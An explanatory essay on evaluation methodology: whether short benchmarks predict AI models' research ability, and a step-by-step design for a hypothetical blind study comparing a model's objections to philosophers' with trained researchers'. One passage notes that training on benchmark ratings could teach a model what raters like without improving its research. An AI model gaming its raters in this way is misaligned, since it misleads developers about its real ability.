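An agent limited to one attempt would succeed 2% of the time. The real agents also learned from each result, so they weren't drawing at random, but the arithmetic explains why poor judgment does so little harm when agents can run many experiments. It also fits another of Chen and colleagues' findings, that 30 runs given a researcher's idea as a starting point did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction.

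A research team can't try 150 four-month projects, and a philosopher can't check her argument against a benchmark after half an hour. Choosing what to work on therefore matters much more for them than it does on small tasks.

Opus 4.8 also did well at ordering LMCA's critiques, but the original authors rejected both of the open-ended projects that its agents carried out for Kirgis and colleagues. Its other results would have been hard to predict from its LMCA score alone. However, one model can't establish a general pattern, and these studies gave it different tools and amounts of time.

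### What would show prediction

To find out whether a short test predicts research ability, researchers would have to record many models' scores on it before seeing any of their research. Each model would then carry out the same full projects, and experts would judge the results without knowing which model produced them. If the test predicts research ability, models with higher scores should tend to produce better research.

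Recording the scores before looking at the research matters because LMCA, ACCoRD, DTBench, TASTE or any weighted average of them could be the predictor. Someone who looked at the research first could probably find a combination that fits it.

A strong correlation can also arise by chance when few models are tested. With eight models, a correlation of 0.71 or stronger in either direction would appear about 5% of the time even if test scores were unrelated to research ability. With 20 models, the 5% threshold falls to 0.44.

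General ability is a further difficulty, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Suppose the short test correlates with research quality at 0.80. Suppose also that general ability correlates with the test at 0.90 and with research quality at 0.85. The correlation that remains between the test and research quality after allowing for general ability is

(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)) ≈ 0.15

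The test would look like an excellent predictor but add very little to what researchers already knew from a general benchmark. Comparing models of similar general ability would help. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score 156 and 158 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. A large difference between their LMCA scores would be informative if the model with the higher score also did better research.

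A developer who plans to train a model on LMCA also needs to know whether raising the score improves the research. Even if LMCA scores predict research ability well, training could teach the model what LMCA's raters like without making it a better researcher. To test this, the developer could train one copy of a model on the ratings, leave another copy unchanged, and have experts blindly review both copies' work on the same projects. If the experts preferred the trained copy's research, that would be better evidence that the training helps than any correlation between different models.

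## Designing an experiment, step by step

A blind comparison can mislead in many ways, most of which researchers have to prevent before any writing or grading begins. The study described here is hypothetical, and its numbers are only examples. It tests whether a language model's objections to unpublished position texts match those of trained researchers. Eighty-six philosophers each write four short position texts and then object to four texts by other people. The model objects to all 344 texts. Another 43 philosophers compare the two objections to each text without knowing who wrote them.

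The team first has to define "match". In this study, the model matches the researchers if graders prefer its objections to theirs about half the time, even if it never makes the same points as the researchers. By contrast, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall distribution of models' ideas with that of ideas in human papers, so a model would match people by having the same kinds of ideas.

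### The texts

The philosophers write texts of about 300 words, each defending one claim. The texts have to be new, because a model may have memorised published replies to old ones. But a new defence of utilitarianism can still be answered with the standard objections, so the philosophers defend narrower claims, for example that you owe an apology for breaking a promise even if the other person has forgotten it.

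The team can test for memorised answers by giving the model only the claim, without the defence. If its objection is as good as the one it writes after reading the whole text, it didn't need the defence, and the team should replace the text. The team also has to keep the texts private. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends this for benchmark questions and answers.

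Some texts should be much harder to criticise than others, because a model might do well only on the easy ones. Two philosophers outside the study rate the difficulty of each text beforehand. Their ratings may be inaccurate. In *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, question writers' difficulty labels on a science test were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. But the team can't instead label a text hard because the researcher's objection to it got a low score, because the model would then tend to outscore the researcher on "hard" texts just because the researcher had done badly on them.

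The team also writes 20 texts with a planted error, to check the graders. One text might argue that a doctor shouldn't let these patients join a drug trial if they can't understand the risks, and that since they can, the doctor should let them join. The team then writes two equally polished objections. The correct one is that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the trial might be too dangerous for anyone. The other is that the argument assumes the patients can't understand the risks, which it doesn't. Competent graders should prefer the correct objection.

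Each grader judges four of these pairs. That is too few to identify a bad grader, since someone who guesses will get at least three right 31% of the time. But the 172 judgments together give a good idea of how well the whole panel can follow an argument. They can't reveal a mistaken intuition that all the graders share.

### Fair conditions

The philosophers have 45 minutes per objection, a limit of 200 words and the same ten background papers as the model. They work under supervision, without internet access, to keep them from submitting a model's objections as their own. They also need a reason to try hard, so a bonus is probably worth paying, but it may not be enough to get their best work. In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues paid $300 for each research idea, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the top five, and participants still ranked their ideas only around the middle of their past work.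 The team should therefore also ask the philosophers how their objections compare with their usual work.

A limit on cost is more meaningful than a limit on time, because the model could write hundreds of objections in the 45 minutes a philosopher takes to write one. If the philosophers earn $60 an hour, each of their objections costs $45, so the model's budget for each text is also $45. Someone who wants to know the best a model can do at any price would choose differently.

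The team develops its prompt on 20 practice texts that it doesn't use in the study, and makes no further changes after this practice round. A poor prompt could make a capable model look weak, but repeatedly adjusting it on the real texts would fit it to those texts and graders. Under the Network's guide, evaluators should record what they changed at each step, why, and how it affected the results.

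The model may write as many drafts as its budget allows, but it has to choose which one to submit itself. This is fair because the philosophers can also think of several objections and submit the best. Extra drafts may help less than independent attempts would. When Si and colleagues had a model write 4,000 ideas on each topic, only about 200 were distinct.

If a person chose the draft, the result would partly measure that person's judgment, and they might choose badly. Baig and colleagues had a model write 40 safety research proposals and entered the two they liked best in a real selection round, where nobody noticed that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74, and the other came last.

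### Hiding the author

A model from a different company rewrites all the objections, whether by people or by the model being tested, in the same plain style. Two philosophers who aren't grading then compare each rewrite with the original, looking especially for lost qualifications. For example, "most people who refuse are afraid" might become "people who refuse are afraid", which turns a sensible objection into a false one. They correct such changes by hand but don't improve anything else.

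Si and colleagues used a similar method. In a small test, experts could tell the rewritten human ideas from the model's only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But the model's ideas were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ideas. The 200-word limit should reduce this difference, and the team can check whether the result changes when it counts only pairs of similar length.

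The team could instead have everyone write in one style from the start, but this might restrict what they can say. Baig and colleagues tried to make human and model proposals similar in style, and suspected that their constraints favoured the model by ruling out many kinds of ideas. But the results didn't change when they removed the proposals they thought had benefited. As a further check, separate graders could compare 40 of the pairs in their original wording.

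After submitting her scores for a pair, each grader guesses which objection the model wrote. If the blinding works, about half the guesses will be right. If 70% are right, the calculation used for the experts who tried to pick out Dennett's answers implies that graders recognise the author in 40% of pairs and guess in the rest. If recognising the author changed one in ten of the verdicts in that 40% from a win for the model to a loss, the model's share of wins would fall by four percentage points. The team would have to report this as a possible bias.

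Comparing the model's win rates when graders guessed correctly and when they guessed wrong is not a reliable way to measure the bias. A grader who thinks models argue well may guess that the better objection came from the model. Her guesses would then be right more often when the model won, even if they had no effect on her scores.

### Assigning graders

Three graders judge each text's pair of objections, which makes 1,032 judgments, or 24 for each of the 43 graders. Each grader scores both objections from 1 to 10 and says which is better. Graders work alone and recheck their own scores, which the team saves before any discussion. The team may also have a model grade the pairs, but those scores don't count towards the main result.

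The team randomizes which objection appears on the left. It matches graders to topics they know and avoids giving them work by colleagues. Si et al. did the latter by excluding people from the same institution. The team also varies which graders share a text. If the same three graders always worked together and gave low scores, nobody could tell whether they were strict or the texts they graded were hard to object to.

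Each grader should see as many objections by people as by the model. Suppose the two are equally good, but a strict grader gives everything a 4 and a generous one gives everything a 7. If the strict grader scores eight of the model's objections and two by people, and the generous grader scores two of the model's and eight by people, the averages are

model: (8 × 4 + 2 × 7) / 10 = 4.6

people: (2 × 4 + 8 × 7) / 10 = 6.4

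The model appears to be far behind only because it got the strict grader more often.

Each grader also judges four pairs in which the same model wrote both objections, in separate runs. Neither run should win much more than half the time. If one does, the procedure may have a fault, such as a website that always shows that run's objection on the left. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check with two samples from the same model.

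### Separating the causes of a score

The analysis treats each score as a sum:

score = average + A + T + G + W + error

A is the difference between the model's objections and people's, which the study is meant to measure. T is how easy the text is to criticise, G is how generous the grader is, and W is how good the individual human writer is compared with the others. When a grader scores both objections to a text, both scores include T and G, so these cancel when the team subtracts one score from the other, but W doesn't cancel, so the study needs many writers.

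A statistical method called a mixed model estimates all these parts together, including how much writers and graders vary. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI benchmarks and uses it to estimate each question's difficulty. The simple sum leaves out any preference some graders have for the way AI models argue. Such a preference raises only the AI model's scores and doesn't cancel out, so the mixed model should also let A differ between graders.

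The team must also decide, before seeing the results, what counts as one observation. In Si and colleagues' 2024 study, reviewers gave the model's top-ranked ideas higher scores for excitement than the human ideas. The difference was statistically significant when each review counted as one observation (p = 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05), but not when the reviews of each idea were averaged (p = 0.08). Si and colleagues reported both results, but a team that could choose afterwards might report only the one it liked.

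### How many pairs?

Suppose graders have no preference between the model and the researchers. With 92 independent pairs, the number in TASTE, the standard error of the model's share of wins is about 5.2 percentage points, so the observed share would have to be just over 60% to differ significantly from 50%. If the model's true share were 60%, the study would detect its advantage only about half the time.

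Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference that matters to them, which they call 80% power. For a true share of 60%, this requires

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.10² ≈ 194

pairs. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula, which also covers scores and repeated answers from the same model.

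But this study tests whether the model matches the researchers, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove a match. With only ten pairs, a study would rarely find a difference even if one existed. The team therefore decides in advance what counts as a match, say a share between 40% and 60%, and claims one only if the whole 95% confidence interval falls in that range. If the two are exactly equal, the team needs about 263 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of being able to claim a match.

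The pairs in this study aren't fully independent, because each philosopher writes four of the objections. An excellent writer might beat the model all four times, which says less about philosophers in general than four wins by different people would. If the results of m pairs that share a writer have a correlation of ρ with each other, the study needs more pairs by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With four objections per writer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3, so the study needs about 342 pairs. Eighty-six writers would produce 344. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess that the team should check in a pilot study, and graders' individual tastes could further raise the number of pairs needed.

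TASTE has this problem too, since its 92 pairs come from 50 proposals. If a proposal appears in ten pairs and a model badly underrates it, that one mistake can lower the model's score by up to about eleven percentage points. If the results on those ten pairs had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 2.7 independent pairs. The effect can also be large on ordinary benchmarks. When Miller recalculated the standard error on DROP, which has several questions about each passage, to account for this, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The questions provided only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would.

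Adding graders per text wouldn't much reduce the number of texts the study needs, but it would make each verdict more reliable. Suppose the model's objection really is better on 60% of the texts. If two graders agree 77% of the time, as they did in TASTE, a majority of three should pick the better objection about 95% of the time, and the model would win on about 59% of the texts. If two graders agree only 58% of the time, the majority would be right about 78% of the time, and the model would win on only about 56%. The study would probably miss the model's advantage.

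If each text takes an hour to write and each pair takes 20 minutes to grade, the participants need about 1,060 hours in total, including the control pairs. Participants in Si and colleagues' 2024 study spent roughly 430 hours writing and reviewing ideas. A smaller study would take less time, but it could detect only larger differences.

### What to fix and report

Before the philosophers write any objections, the team publishes a dated plan that it can't change later. The plan should state:

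- the model's version, prompt, tools and spending limit, and how it chooses one draft
- the main result, which is the share of texts on which most graders prefer the model's objection
- the range that counts as a match, and how many pairs the study will collect before it stops
- how often graders must prefer the correct objection to the planted-error texts, say 85% of the time
- what happens to late or overlong objections, and whether a refusal by the model counts as a loss
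- the statistical analysis, including any comparison of easy and hard texts

Si and colleagues did something similar for a planned comparison with accepted conference papers. They saved the model's ideas and registered their analysis before the conference announced its accepted papers. They also disclosed what they had expected from their 2024 study. Two of the three researchers had predicted no difference, and one that the AI would do better. Disclosing these predictions helps readers judge whether the researchers' hopes may have influenced their many small decisions.

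Afterwards, the team should report enough about the philosophers for readers to know whom the model was compared with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they had, as well as any differences between the human test and the model's. Here, those differences would include the supervision and the many drafts the model was allowed to write.

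The team should also publish the standard errors and how it calculated them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A single run can also be misleading. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, notes that the same model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

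### What each result would show

Dividing the 344 pairs by the 1.3 adjustment gives an effective sample size of about 265, so the 95% confidence interval extends about six points on either side of the result.

| Model's share of wins | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% to 66% | Graders prefer the model's objections |
| 55% | 49% to 61% | Neither a match nor a difference |
| 50%, and graders pass the planted-error check | 44% to 56% | The model matches the researchers within the chosen range |
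| 50%, and graders fail the check | 44% to 56% | No conclusion about quality |
| 40% | 34% to 46% | Graders prefer the researchers' objections |

The planted errors matter most when the result is close to 50%. Baig and colleagues had researchers compare human safety proposals with a model's, and each side won about half the time. But the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to noise. Graders who choose at random produce an apparent tie. Low agreement can also mean that the two proposals in each pair are about equally good. If graders agree poorly on the real pairs but almost always choose correctly on the planted ones, equal quality becomes a more plausible explanation, though the planted errors may just be easier to judge.

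A 40% result wouldn't show that the model lacks the ability, because a better prompt or a larger budget might bring it out. Even if the model won 60% of the time, it might not beat philosophers at their best, since those in the study had only 45 minutes. An overall result of 50% could come from a model that wins 65% of the time on easy texts and 35% on hard ones, and someone who wanted help with difficult research would care much more about the 35%. With half the texts in each group, the intervals would be about nine points either side, so the study could detect a split that large.

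Some objections seem strong only until somebody answers them. In the follow-up study by Si and colleagues, the model's research ideas lost their lead once people had carried them out. The comparable test for an objection is a reply from the person who wrote the position text. In a second round, that person could write a 100-word reply to each of the two objections without knowing who wrote them, and new graders could judge how strong each objection still is. If the model won 60% of the pairs before the replies and 45% afterwards, its objections were probably better at impressing graders than at withstanding replies.
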